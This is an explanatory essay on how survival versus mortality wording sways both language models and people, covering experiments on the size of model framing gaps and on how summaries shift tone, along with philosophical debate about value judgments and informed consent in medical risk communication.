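| Model | Safe option, positive frame | Safe option, negative frame | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to two cards | Gap, up to four cards |
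|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding. Without cards, four of the six models had a larger gap than the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found among students in 1981.

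The gap was smaller with two cards than with none in every model, but this doesn't prove that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble. In the positive frame, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so a push towards safety would mostly change choices in the negative frame and narrow the gap. The task format also changed, because models with cards answered in two steps.

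The cards offer a hint that reading both frames, with the original wording still available, may not be enough to close the gap for every model. The card about benefits described what each option would save, and the card about the worst case described what it would lose. Llama 4 Maverick often opened both, but its gap was still 28 points with three cards and 32 with four.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain." Without the outbreak scenario, the gap was at most one point for GPT-4.1 and three for GPT-4o. The models may have learned the usual human response to this famous problem from their training data, or they may respond strongly to any mention of death. If the second explanation is right, tests that never mention death could underestimate how strongly models respond to "10% die".

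Paraphrasing the scenarios also changed the gap without cards, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. A developer who tests a medical chatbot with only one version of a question could therefore get a misleading result.

In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior (2025) asks whether models should reproduce human framing effects or avoid them. The answer depends partly on what the model is for. Researchers who use a model to predict how patients will respond to a leaflet need it to show a framing effect about as large as the patients' own. GPT-4 would have been a poor substitute for physicians in the lung cancer case, because its effect was nearly twice as large as theirs. A patient who wants advice has no such reason to want the effect reproduced.

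The newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in these experiments were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the experiments tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models, so the percentages above may not apply to them. But we can't assume that later models have solved the problem, since GPT-5 changed its recommendation slightly more often than the older GPT-4.1-mini.

### How summaries change the tone

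Models also affect the framing of information when they rewrite it for someone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the tone of the original text in 26.42% of cases, averaged across the models they tested. This kind of framing is broader than survival and mortality wording, because a summary can leave out facts as well as restate them.

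*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, gives more detail on which changes were common. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. In this version, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases on average.

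Most of the changes were to or from neutral. Among the reviews, the most common change, from positive to neutral, occurred in 6% to 7% of cases for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in only 2% to 4% of reviews. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the advice also shifted often to or from a middle category and rarely reversed.

Some of the recorded changes may reflect doubtful labels. In one example, a customer praises a tablet but ends by saying that it has too little storage and a poor battery and is going back to the shop. GPT-4o-mini labelled this review neutral and its summary negative. The summary mentions the praise, the faults and the return, so it doesn't clearly misrepresent the review.

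The published research also tested the effect on readers. In an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university describes this as being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes readers of the summaries about 60% more likely to buy in relative terms.

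The researchers chose summaries that had changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. The result shows how much such a change can influence people, but not how much an ordinary summary does. If 2% of summaries turned a negative review positive, and each of these raised the share of people who would buy by 32 percentage points, the average increase across all summaries would be only about 0.6 points, although smaller changes in tone could add to it.

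The models were also old or small. They were GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, the largest being Gemma 3 27B. The findings are a reason to test how current models summarise medical documents, but not an estimate of how often those models change the tone.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods to fix the problem, and none worked for everything. Telling Llama 3 8B to avoid framing bias barely changed how often it changed the framing, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% for news. Making negative words less likely reduced the rate for reviews to 13.6%. That method would be a poor choice for medical answers, because making a negative word like "die" less likely would push the model towards the survival frame.

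### Which frame would a patient read?

None of the studies above measured how often models use a survival frame, a mortality frame or both when they tell a patient about a risk. None directly tested whether a model copies the frame of the patient's question, though two offer clues.

Zhang and colleagues had three people rate 140 pairs of answers without knowing which frame the questions had used. They rated answers to negatively framed questions as making the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and giving more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). The researchers didn't count how often the models repeated the wording of the user's frame.

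Yun and colleagues compared the numbers that appeared in each pair of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.01 to 0.08 lower when the questions had opposite wording, a difference they considered negligible. The overlap would fall if models sometimes wrote "90%" after a positive question and "10%" after a negative one, but it could also fall because the answers discussed different results.

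A direct experiment would be fairly simple. A model would read a record stating that 90 of 100 patients survived the first month after an operation and 10 died. Half of the records would mention the survivors first, and half the deaths. The model would then answer one of three questions:

- How likely am I to survive?
- How likely am I to die?
- How risky is my operation?

Raters who didn't know which question had been asked would sort the answers by whether they gave the survival figure, the mortality figure or both, and which came first. The question about risk would show which frame the model tends to use when the patient has mentioned neither survival nor death. Comparing answers to the "survive" and "die" questions would show how much the model copies the patient's frame. If 50% of answers gave only the mortality figure after "die" and 20% did so after "survive", the patient's wording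 would account for a difference of 30 percentage points.

When someone asks how likely they are to die, a 10% chance of death is a direct answer, so a model isn't wrong just because it copies the question's framing. The more important result would be how often it adds that 90% survive. Developers can write rules about framing, but only a test of this kind would show whether their models follow them.

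The experiment would need about 390 answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, assuming rates near 50% and the usual 5% significance threshold. The answers should cover many operations, since repeated answers about one operation would probably be very similar.

They could also vary the usual survival rate for comparable operations, giving it as 85% in some records and 95% in others. This would show whether a model's choice of frame, like a surgeon's, carries information about how the operation compares with others.

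A further experiment could test whether framing affects doctors who read a prognosis from an algorithm. The human studies suggest it would, since physicians in the lung cancer experiment and medical students advising patients both responded to the frame. But doctors might give less weight to the wording if they know that the software states every patient's prognosis as a chance of death.

To test this, researchers could give doctors the same patient's record with either "90% survive" or "10% die", attribute the figure to either an algorithm or a colleague, and ask whether they would recommend surgery. Detecting a framing effect 15 points smaller for the algorithm would take about 350 doctors in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total. A smaller study could still show whether doctors respond to an algorithm's frame at all. If they do, researchers could add a group that sees both figures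 to test whether this simple change reduces the effect.

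## Is an AI system's choice of frame a value judgment?

An AI system that tells a patient "90% survive" could have said "10% die", which is equally true. Philosophers of science have long asked whether experts can report what they know without bringing in their values. Whether the system's choice of wording involves a judgment about what matters is a new form of that question.

### The value-free ideal

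The value-free ideal is the view that social and ethical values should play no part in reaching and reporting scientific results. Elliott and Richards explain in *An Introduction to Values and Science* that its supporters still let scientists choose topics for ethical reasons, such as studying cancer to save lives, and let governments consider values when they use the results. Supporters also accept "epistemic" values, such as predictive accuracy, that help scientists find the truth. They object to other values influencing how scientists decide what the evidence shows.

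One reason for the value-free ideal is that wishes are not evidence. A surgeon who enjoys operating should not report 95% survival when the records show 90%. Another reason is the listener's freedom to decide. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that people rely on scientific findings in their private decisions, and that they would lose some autonomy if moral assumptions had shaped those findings.

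The choice of frame raises the worry about autonomy, since some patients' decisions depend on which figure the speaker gives. Wishful thinking isn't a concern here, because both of the surgeon's figures are correct. Yet Elliott notes in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that decisions about how to select and frame information typically fall outside the core of scientific reasoning that the ideal protects. A speaker could therefore technically comply with the ideal and still word every risk to encourage surgery.

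According to Elliott and Richards, most philosophers of science now reject the ideal, although it still has defenders. The most influential argument against it is about mistakes.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the surgeon's 90%

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

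The argument clearly applies to an AI system that has to answer "Will I survive?" with a yes or a no. If the probability is 90%, the system can say yes only if 90% is high enough. Whether it is depends on how bad it would be to reassure a patient who then dies, compared with frightening one who would have lived, and survival statistics don't measure that.

An obvious way to avoid a value judgment is to report the probability and let the patient decide. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defends this approach with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might go to children or to pet monkeys. The probability that the batch contains no active virus could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. A scientist who declares the vaccine acceptable or unacceptable will therefore give either the doctor or the vet the wrong advice, but one who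 reports the probability can help both. Similarly, knowing that a treatment has a 90% survival rate is useful to a patient whether the alternative is a drug with 85% survival or one with 95%. If the patient cares only about survival, "yes, have it" would be bad advice when the alternative has 95%.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, so scientists must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that these might be fatal to it.

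Framing creates a separate difficulty for Jeffrey, who wanted the scientist to report only probabilities and leave the decision to the doctor and the vet. The probabilities don't determine whether a patient is told of a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death, so someone has to choose. A scientist who reports only a probability still has to word it, and the wording can influence what the doctor and the vet decide.

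Better evidence reduces inductive risk but would not remove this difficulty. If 90 of 100 patients in the records survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If 9,000 of 10,000 survived, the range narrows to between 89.4% and 90.6%, and a serious error is much less likely. Even then, the speaker has to choose between "90% survive" and "10% die". Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's conclusion, partly by considering the form in which scientists must communicate their results.

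### Why accuracy cannot pick the frame

A developer might hope that measuring an AI system's accuracy would show which frame it should use. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Changing from a survival frame to a mortality frame replaces p with 1 − p and o with 1 − o, which leaves the score unchanged:

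((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = (o − p)² = (p − o)²

The log score, another common measure, punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Its formula is −[o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)]. The same replacement gives −[(1 − o) ln(1 − p) + o ln p], which has the same two terms in the opposite order. These are the scores for the surgeon's patients:

| Patient | Brier score, "90% survive" | Brier score, "10% die" | Log score, either frame |
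|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | 0.105 |
| Dies | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | 2.303 |
| Average if 90 of 100 survive | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.325 |

Calibration doesn't help a system choose between the frames either. If the forecast is 90% survival, or equivalently 10% mortality, and only 87% of the patients survive, both figures are off by three points, so the two frames are equally badly calibrated.

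A scoring rule can treat the frames differently. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty whenever the event in the sentence failed to happen, "90% survive" would score 0.171 on average and "10% die" would score 0.099. But this rule measures accuracy poorly, because a speaker who believed that 90% survive could get a better score by saying 82%. Other lopsided rules avoid that flaw, but the developer still has to decide which outcome deserves the heavier penalty.

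### The argument that framing requires a value judgment

We can now state the case for calling the choice of frame a value judgment:

1. A sentence that gives one probability mentions one of the two outcomes and leaves the other unstated.
2. The outcome it mentions predictably changes what some listeners decide.
3. "90% survive" and "10% die" are both true and equally well calibrated, so truth and calibration do not favour either.
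4. Therefore, any reason for choosing one of them must concern what matters, such as whether unwanted surgery is worse than missing an operation that would have helped.

The conclusion goes a little too far. A sentence can be true and well calibrated but still leave the listener with a false belief, so a speaker could choose the frame that misleads people least. In the study of a safe drug in pregnancy, the women who read the positive wording overestimated the danger less. Information leakage could also be a reason to prefer one frame. If the operation has a better survival rate than most, "90% survive" may give the patient a more accurate idea of how it compares.

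Choosing a frame for this kind of reason is compatible with the value-free ideal, because the speaker is only trying to give the listener accurate beliefs. But these reasons can conflict. Suppose the operation is worse than usual, so "10% die" gives patients a better idea of how it compares but also leads them to overestimate the danger. The speaker then faces Rudner's problem again and has to decide which misunderstanding is worse.

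The argument therefore holds only if both frames leave listeners equally well informed. In that case, any reason for preferring one frame must depend on a judgment about what matters. For a round figure like 90%, the two frames may often be almost equally informative.

### Which frame does less harm?

A simple model shows what such a reason might look like. Consider 100 patients who hear only the operation's figure. All of them would have the operation after hearing "90% survive", but would refuse it and take the drug after hearing "10% die". Let q be the share of these patients who are better off with surgery. Each patient who wrongly has surgery suffers a loss of a, and each who wrongly refuses it suffers a loss of b. The average harm per patient is:

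- Survival frame: (1 − q) × a
- Mortality frame: q × b

The survival frame does less harm when (1 − q)a < qb, that is, when q > a/(a + b).

We can take values for a and b from the two patients described at the start. The patient who cares only about staying alive loses 0.05 by wrongly refusing surgery (0.90 − 0.85), and the patient who expects lasting pain loses 0.13 by wrongly having it (0.85 − 0.72). Suppose 60 of the 100 patients are like the first and 40 like the second, so q is 0.60. The threshold is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.05), or about 0.72. Because q is below the threshold, the mortality frame does less harm, even though most of the patients would be better off with surgery.

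A different way of measuring harm gives the opposite answer:

| What counts as harm | q | a | b | a/(a + b) | Total harm, survival frame | Total harm, mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient's loss by their own ratings | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Each choice that goes against the patient's own ratings | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 60 |
| Each additional death | 1.00 | none | 0.05 | below 1 | 0 | 5 |

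In the last row, every patient counts as better off with surgery because only death matters and the drug leads to five more deaths per 100 patients.

Several of the inputs are facts, even if they are hard to find out. They include the two survival rates, the number of patients whose choice depends on the frame, and how much each patient would mind living with pain. Patients' ratings of that pain express their values, but researchers could find out the ratings with a survey. Some versions of the value-free ideal would allow a scientist to use them, such as one Elliott describes that excludes only the scientist's own values.

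The speaker's choice of row, however, is a value judgment that no survey can settle. A speaker who uses the first row assumes that one patient's loss of 0.13 is comparable with another's loss of 0.05, and that large losses for a few people can outweigh small losses for many. A speaker who uses the last row overrules the 40 patients who would rather accept a higher risk of death than live in pain.

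The threshold a/(a + b) also links framing to Rudner's argument. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) derives a threshold of the same form for how probable a successful result must be before an ideal scientist should rely on a method. In Dressel's formula, a is how much worse it is to make an error than to avoid it, and b is how much worse it is to miss a truth than to find it. The model of framing replaces that probability with the share of listeners who would benefit.

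Real patients would complicate the model. Some patients whose choice depends on the frame have no settled preference between surgery and the drug. They can't choose wrongly by their own standards, so they don't belong in q. If patients also heard the drug's mortality rate of 15%, "10% die" might encourage them to choose surgery. The two lines of the formula would then change places.

### When the patient's question sets the frame

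The patient sometimes appears to choose the frame. If a patient asks "How likely am I to die?", a system can answer "10%" without having a view about whether surgery would be good for them.

In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) distinguishes between promoting a value and presupposing it. Scientists can tell a government how to achieve a goal it has chosen without endorsing that goal, as long as they make clear that the goal came from outside science. This distinction offers a way to defend an AI system that answers in the patient's own terms, since it could similarly be presupposing the patient's values without promoting them.

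The defence is partly right, but many questions don't settle the frame. A patient may ask "How risky is my operation?" or paste in hospital notes and ask what they mean. As Zhang and colleagues point out, people describe the same uncertainty in terms of either success or failure, and a system can't expect them to use a standard wording.

A patient's choice of words is also a weaker instruction than a government's choice of policy. Someone who types "die" out of fear has asked about death, but hasn't asked for an answer that makes them more likely to refuse surgery. A developer who makes the system match the wording of every question decides, in effect, that frightened patients will hear more about deaths. In the model, suppose the 60 patients who would benefit from surgery all ask about dying, and the other 40 all ask about surviving. Matching their wording would lead all 100 to the wrong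 choice, but would lead all 100 to the right one if the two groups' questions were swapped.

### Conventions and coin tosses

A speaker could also choose the frame for no reason. Betz imagines a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die, and observes that it is hard to say which value judgment the scientist has made. If an AI system picked "survive" or "die" at random, we could not infer from its answer that it or its developer considered unwanted surgery better or worse than missed surgery.

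This is a sound objection to the claim that every choice of frame expresses a value judgment, though it leaves open whether tossing a coin is a good policy. Dressel considers an ideal scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the progress of science above other aims, and concludes that this scientist can ignore the social consequences of a scientific decision. Someone can ignore consequences without approving of them. A funding agency, for example, may ignore the effect of a rejection on an applicant's career, but may not set out to damage that career.

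Dressel argues, however, that ethical values should break the tie when two options are equally good for science, because using them doesn't make the science worse and choosing at random would give up a benefit for no reason. Two frames that inform listeners equally well are tied in this way. In the first row of the table, a coin toss would cause an average harm of 4.1, compared with 3.0 for the mortality frame. In the second row, it would lead to 50 wrong choices, compared with 40 for the survival frame. A coin toss always does more harm than the better frame and less than the worse one, so it might appeal to a developer who can't decide how to measure harm.

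A convention, like a coin flip, could settle which frame a system uses. If every hospital quoted survival rates, a system could follow the custom without considering whether that frame encouraged surgery. But the people who set or defend the custom would still need a reason for it. Similarly, Schroeder argues in *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers* that a code of ethics telling scientists to follow the norms of their field can't help them decide what those norms should be.

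Schroeder also gives an example in which honesty, clarity and convention together leave the choice open. The Global Burden of Disease study ranked the world's health problems for 2016 by the years of healthy life lost to each. Heart disease came first with 174.6 million years. No cancer appeared in the top 15 because the researchers ranked each type separately, which put lung cancer 19th. All cancers together accounted for 213.2 million years, and other health statistics do group them. Both rankings are true and easy to understand, but a government might spend its money differently depending on which one it saw.

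### Giving both figures

The most practical objection is that a speaker can give both the survival and mortality figures. Evidence suggests that the wording then has much less influence on the patient.

Betz similarly defends the value-free ideal by having scientists say more. Scientists who are unsure can report a range of values, compare the results of several models, or state a finding that holds only under certain assumptions. Betz claims that they can always weaken a statement until it is as well established as the fact that coal burns. Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors, under which the form of a finding depends on how much scientists know. If they understand a process poorly, they can say so.

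Stating uncertainty doesn't remove a frame, though. "Between 83% and 94% survive" is as one-sided as "90% survive", because the same range could be stated as "between 6% and 17% die". Betz's approach helps with framing only if the additional information includes the outcome the speaker left out.

Other philosophers doubt that Betz's approach works even for uncertainty. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the climate panel still has to "translate" its claims. Carrier doubts that scientists could recommend a suitable mix of climate measures using only practically certain statements. Elliott and Richards add that experts must weigh completeness against ease of understanding, which also depends on values.

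These criticisms are weaker when the system gives both the survival and mortality rates for a single operation. The second figure adds only a few words and no further uncertainty, because it follows from the first by subtraction. Balancing completeness and clarity becomes much harder if the system also has to decide whether to mention infections, lasting pain and five-year survival.

### Relevance and the patient's goals

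Schroeder argues more generally that communication can't be value-free, because anyone who reports results has to consider what is important, useful or relevant, and these ideas only make sense relative to a set of values or goals. An AI system that reports deaths in the first month and leaves out lasting pain has treated survival as more relevant, although many patients care about both.

But the goals don't have to be the speaker's. Dressel points out that once someone has set a goal, whether an option serves it is a question about means, not values. If a patient says they want to see their daughter's wedding in June, survival until June is relevant, and the system doesn't have to decide how much a wedding matters. Carrier's method covers cases where the patient hasn't stated a goal. The system could say, "If staying alive matters more to you than avoiding lasting pain, the operation is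 the better choice." The condition states the value judgment explicitly, so the patient can reject that judgment.

Schroeder's claim also applies more to which facts a speaker mentions than to how the speaker words them. A patient who wants to live has a reason to ask about survival rather than the length of the scar. But that goal gives the patient no reason to prefer "90% survive" to "10% die", since both figures give the same chance of living.

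### Does the system make the judgment, or its developer?

Even if one frame leads to more surgery, that doesn't show that anybody made a judgment. A letter about an operation might put some patients off if it arrived on a gloomy day, but the postal worker who delivered it would have made no judgment about surgery.

Elliott and Richards, following the philosopher Ward, distinguish four ways a choice can involve values. Values can motivate the choice, justify it, cause it or be affected by it. The framing experiments show only that the choice of frame affects things people value, such as their health, not that values motivated the speaker. The argument from calibration concerns justification. It shows that anyone defending one of two equally informative frames has to appeal to values, even if values played no part in the original choice.

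It is doubtful that a language model has motives. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model's "judgment" is only a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, learned from other text, and that its output reflects no values or goals of its own. On this view, a model might write "90% survive" rather than "10% die" simply because similar sentences appeared more often in its training data.

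This is a good objection to saying that the model itself has judged surgery to be worthwhile. It would not excuse the developer, who chooses the training data, writes the system's instructions and decides what to test. A developer can also change a model's wording without meaning to. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training models to express open-mindedness, justice or personalisation made them use more empathetic language and offer users more validation. The experiments did not cover survival and mortality frames, but a developer who wants a kinder chatbot might end up with one that tends to use the survival frame.

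Calling this unintended result a value judgment about surgery would be an exaggeration, since the developer may never have thought about frames. But once a developer knows that the wording affects patients' choices, leaving it unchanged is a decision that needs a justification. Rudner similarly argued that scientists who refuse to think about the value judgments in their work will still make them, but haphazardly.

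### An unavoidable frame and an avoidable judgment

"Some frame is unavoidable" and "a value judgment is unavoidable" are separate claims, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

An answer that gives only the survival rate or only the mortality rate necessarily frames the probability one way. An AI system can give both rates, but it still has to choose how to present them.

The claim that every choice of frame involves a value judgment is false if it means that someone makes one each time a system answers. A system can choose at random, follow a custom or repeat the most common phrase from its training data, and none of these requires anyone to compare the harm of unwanted surgery with the harm of missed surgery.

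Despite the objections, a narrower claim holds. A developer who knows that the frame influences patients can't justify a framing policy by accuracy alone when the alternatives inform people equally well. This applies to policies meant to be neutral too. A developer who has the system give both the survival and mortality figures to avoid swaying patients presumably thinks that patients should decide for themselves. Even Betz's defence of the value-free ideal appeals to democracy and personal autonomy.

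But some value judgments are much less controversial than others. Dressel argues that scientists do not unfairly impose their values when nobody affected would want the option those values rule out. Rudner mentions the scientists who had to decide, before the first atomic explosion, whether they were sure enough that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. They had to judge how bad that would be, but nobody could have wanted it. Few patients would object to hearing both figures, so a developer who chooses that policy imposes very little on them. A developer who always uses the survival frame because surgery saves lives relies on a judgment that the 40 patients in the model who dread lasting pain would reject.

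## Does a frame that steers a person undermine consent?

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation after hearing that 90% of patients survive, but would have refused after hearing that 10% die. Philosophers disagree about whether this agreement counts as valid consent.

Consent makes it permissible for a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid when the patient is capable of deciding, has adequate information and agrees voluntarily. In this case the surgeon has made no threats and the patient is capable of deciding, so the dispute is about whether the wording left the patient less informed or less free.

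### Agreement that depends on the wording

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, argues that if a frame steers a patient into agreeing to an operation, that agreement has no bearing on whether the surgeon may operate. If a surgeon says only "I recommend an operation", and the patient agrees but would refuse on learning that some patients die, the agreement is not informed enough. What the patient would say after a fuller description therefore counts against what they actually said.

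Hanna then considers a patient who agrees to an operation under the survival frame but would refuse it under the mortality frame, when the two descriptions are equally informative. The patient seems to have given up the right not to be operated on by agreeing, but also seems to have kept it, given the refusal under the other frame. Since both descriptions are adequate, neither response settles whether the patient has given up the right.

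Hanna rejects two arguments that consent can be valid despite framing effects. The first is that anyone with enough information can give valid consent, but this leaves out everything else that affects a choice. The second relies on what the patient would choose if framing had no effect on them. Chwang agrees that this fails, because a surgeon can't find out what that choice would be and needs the patient's actual consent anyway. Hanna concludes that if framing makes consent invalid, we may have to reconsider whether consent can waive rights at all.

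Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, argues that a patient's consent can be valid even if another frame would have reversed the choice. This seems right. If a surgeon doesn't disclose the risk of death, it matters that the patient would have refused had they known, because this shows that they lacked a relevant fact. Being willing to refuse when the same probability is worded differently doesn't show that. The patient may be so torn between the operation and a drug that almost anything could change the decision.

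Gelinas also allows that a mortality frame may not be an adequate description on its own if such frames regularly leave people with a poorer understanding and the speaker knows this. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, because the jurors understood mortality curves less well than survival curves. So if a patient's choice reverses when the frame changes, the surgeon should check what the patient has understood.

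Hanna's puzzle also treats agreement and refusal alike, but medical practice treats them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and beneficial operation because of a simple misunderstanding. Even if there is no time to correct the mistake, doctors may not strap the patient down and operate. A refusal given after hearing "10% die" similarly rules out the operation, however much the wording affected the answer.

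### May a doctor use the effect?

In *Nudging and Informed Consent*, Cohen (2013) sees the effect of wording on patients as an opportunity to nudge them, which means predictably changing their choices without removing options. Doctors sometimes have to choose between overriding a patient's decision and letting the patient make a bad one, and a nudge might avoid both. Cohen concedes that nudging can improperly exploit people's cognitive weaknesses, but defends it in many other circumstances.

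Chwang replies to several of Cohen's arguments. One is that the purpose of consent is to prevent coercion and deception, and a true survival figure involves neither. Chwang answers that this assumes what Cohen needs to prove, because other things can invalidate consent too. For example, a very drunk person's consent to sex is invalid even if nobody threatened or deceived them.

Cohen also points out that the patient has actually agreed, whereas the refusal is only hypothetical. But the same is true of a patient whose surgeon never mentioned the deaths. A third argument is that autonomy comes before a patient's interests, but we should interpret autonomy to serve those interests where we can. Chwang objects that this would let doctors leave patients ignorant whenever ignorance led to a good choice.

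These replies depend on framing being like ignorance, and Chwang argues that it is. A customer can validly agree to buy a bicycle without hearing about the risk of injury, or after hearing only that 90% of riders are satisfied. Consent to surgery has a stricter standard because more is at stake and the surgeon knows far more than the patient. It must be informed because ignorance makes an autonomous choice less likely, and Chwang thinks inconsistent reasoning does the same. Chwang therefore concludes that medical consent should be "informed and debiased", with doctors trying to remove the influence of the frame as well as the patient's ignorance.

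A patient steered by a frame is only partly like an uninformed patient. A patient who never hears about deaths can't work out how many there are, but one who hears "90% survive" can subtract to get the death rate. Some patients who respond to the frame have no settled preference, and others reasonably infer something from the surgeon's choice of words. The comparison works best for a patient who has a clear preference but fails to consider it after hearing the word "die". Like an uninformed patient, this patient makes a choice that their own aims don't support.

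Chwang expects doctors to deal with only the most important biases, and a good-faith effort may be enough. They don't have to remove every bias, just as they don't have to teach patients chemistry. A doctor who gives a survival rate could meet this standard by adding the mortality rate. It is reasonable to ask this of a surgeon, even if many patients who heard only one figure have given valid consent.

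### Trivial reasons and valid choices

Director argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that Hanna expects too much of consent, because people often consent for trivial reasons. Suppose a customer orders the salad special but would have ordered the steak if the waiter had mentioned it. It would be absurd for the waiter to refuse to bring the salad. Hanna could say that consent is invalid only if it depends on something that ought to be irrelevant. Director replies that this standard would allow interference with competent adults merely because they reason badly.

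This is a good reply to Hanna, but it doesn't justify deliberate steering. A waiter who mentions the steak tells the customer about another dish, whereas the surgeon describes the same operation in different words. The waiter also isn't choosing what to mention in order to get a particular answer.

Another of Director's examples does include this intention. A furniture seller says that 90% of couches last more than five years, knowing that the customer is more likely to buy one after hearing this than after hearing that 10% don't. The sale still seems valid. But the customer knows that the seller wants to sell a couch, while a patient relies on the surgeon for advice. Director accepts that doctors have a duty to benefit their patients and that sellers have no such duty to customers. In Director's view, a doctor who fails in this duty acts wrongly, but the patient's consent is still valid.

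The doctor's role is hard to separate from the standard for consent in this way, because a speaker's role seems to affect how much the listener must be told. A surgeon who doesn't mention deaths may not have valid consent, even though a bicycle seller can make a valid sale without mentioning injuries. Director agrees that doctors have to disclose more than sellers do, but argues that a doctor withholds nothing by choosing one frame. The defence therefore depends on the claim that both frames give patients the same information.

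### Can an equivalent statement deceive?

A true statement can deceive, because deception depends on what the statement leads people to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who states a grim prognosis in obscure Latin so that the patient will stay hopeful. Director argues that framing effects can't be deceptive "by definition", because the two statements are logically equivalent, but their equivalence doesn't rule out that one of them misleads people.

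Yeo argues in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that survival and mortality frames can mislead in a similar way. Yeo relies on Mandel's suggestion that people hear "10 die" as "at least 10 die". In one of Mandel's experiments, with 147 people, 64% said they had understood such numbers as minimums and 30% as exact figures. Another experiment, with 228 people, included either "at least" or "exactly" in the disease problem. With "at least", 67.7% chose inconsistently in the usual direction, but with "exactly", 73.3% chose consistently.

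On this reading, the mortality frame could mislead people more than the survival frame. A patient who takes "at least 10 die" to mean that every number of deaths from 10 to 100 is equally likely would expect 55 deaths on average, while one who understood "at least 90 survive" in the same way would expect only 5. Few people can be this far off, and Yeo notes that people may instead give more weight to numbers near the stated one.

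However, the evidence for Yeo's argument is weak. Yeo acknowledges that other researchers failed to replicate the finding that framing effects depend on people reading the numbers as minimums. People may also have said they read them this way to justify their earlier choices. Al (2024), in *Is framing of treatment options misleading?*, doubts that Mandel's experiments apply to treatment decisions. Yeo argues that, despite the failed replications, a reasonable suspicion of misunderstanding is enough, because a doctor can prevent the misunderstanding by adding "exactly" or the second figure.

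Information leakage gives a further reason to reject Director's claim, since patients may take "90% survive" as a sign that the operation is safer than most. That impression is correct if the operation is safer than most, but a surgeon who used those words to make an unusually dangerous operation seem so would be deceiving the patient with a true statement.

A frame can also inform. Hurshman (2025), in *Nudging as informing*, defends some nudges because they direct patients' attention to things they ought to consider. Patients depend on doctors to point out what matters, and a mortality frame could do this for someone who hasn't taken in that the operation might kill them. But this justifies a frame only if it improves the patient's understanding, not simply because it leads to the decision the doctor prefers.

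### Is it manipulation?

Steering could be manipulative even if the patient ends up with no false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation into three kinds, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Deliberate framing fits the first kind fairly well, because patients rarely notice that the surgeon could have used the other figure, but it fits pressure poorly, because a patient who says no faces no penalty.

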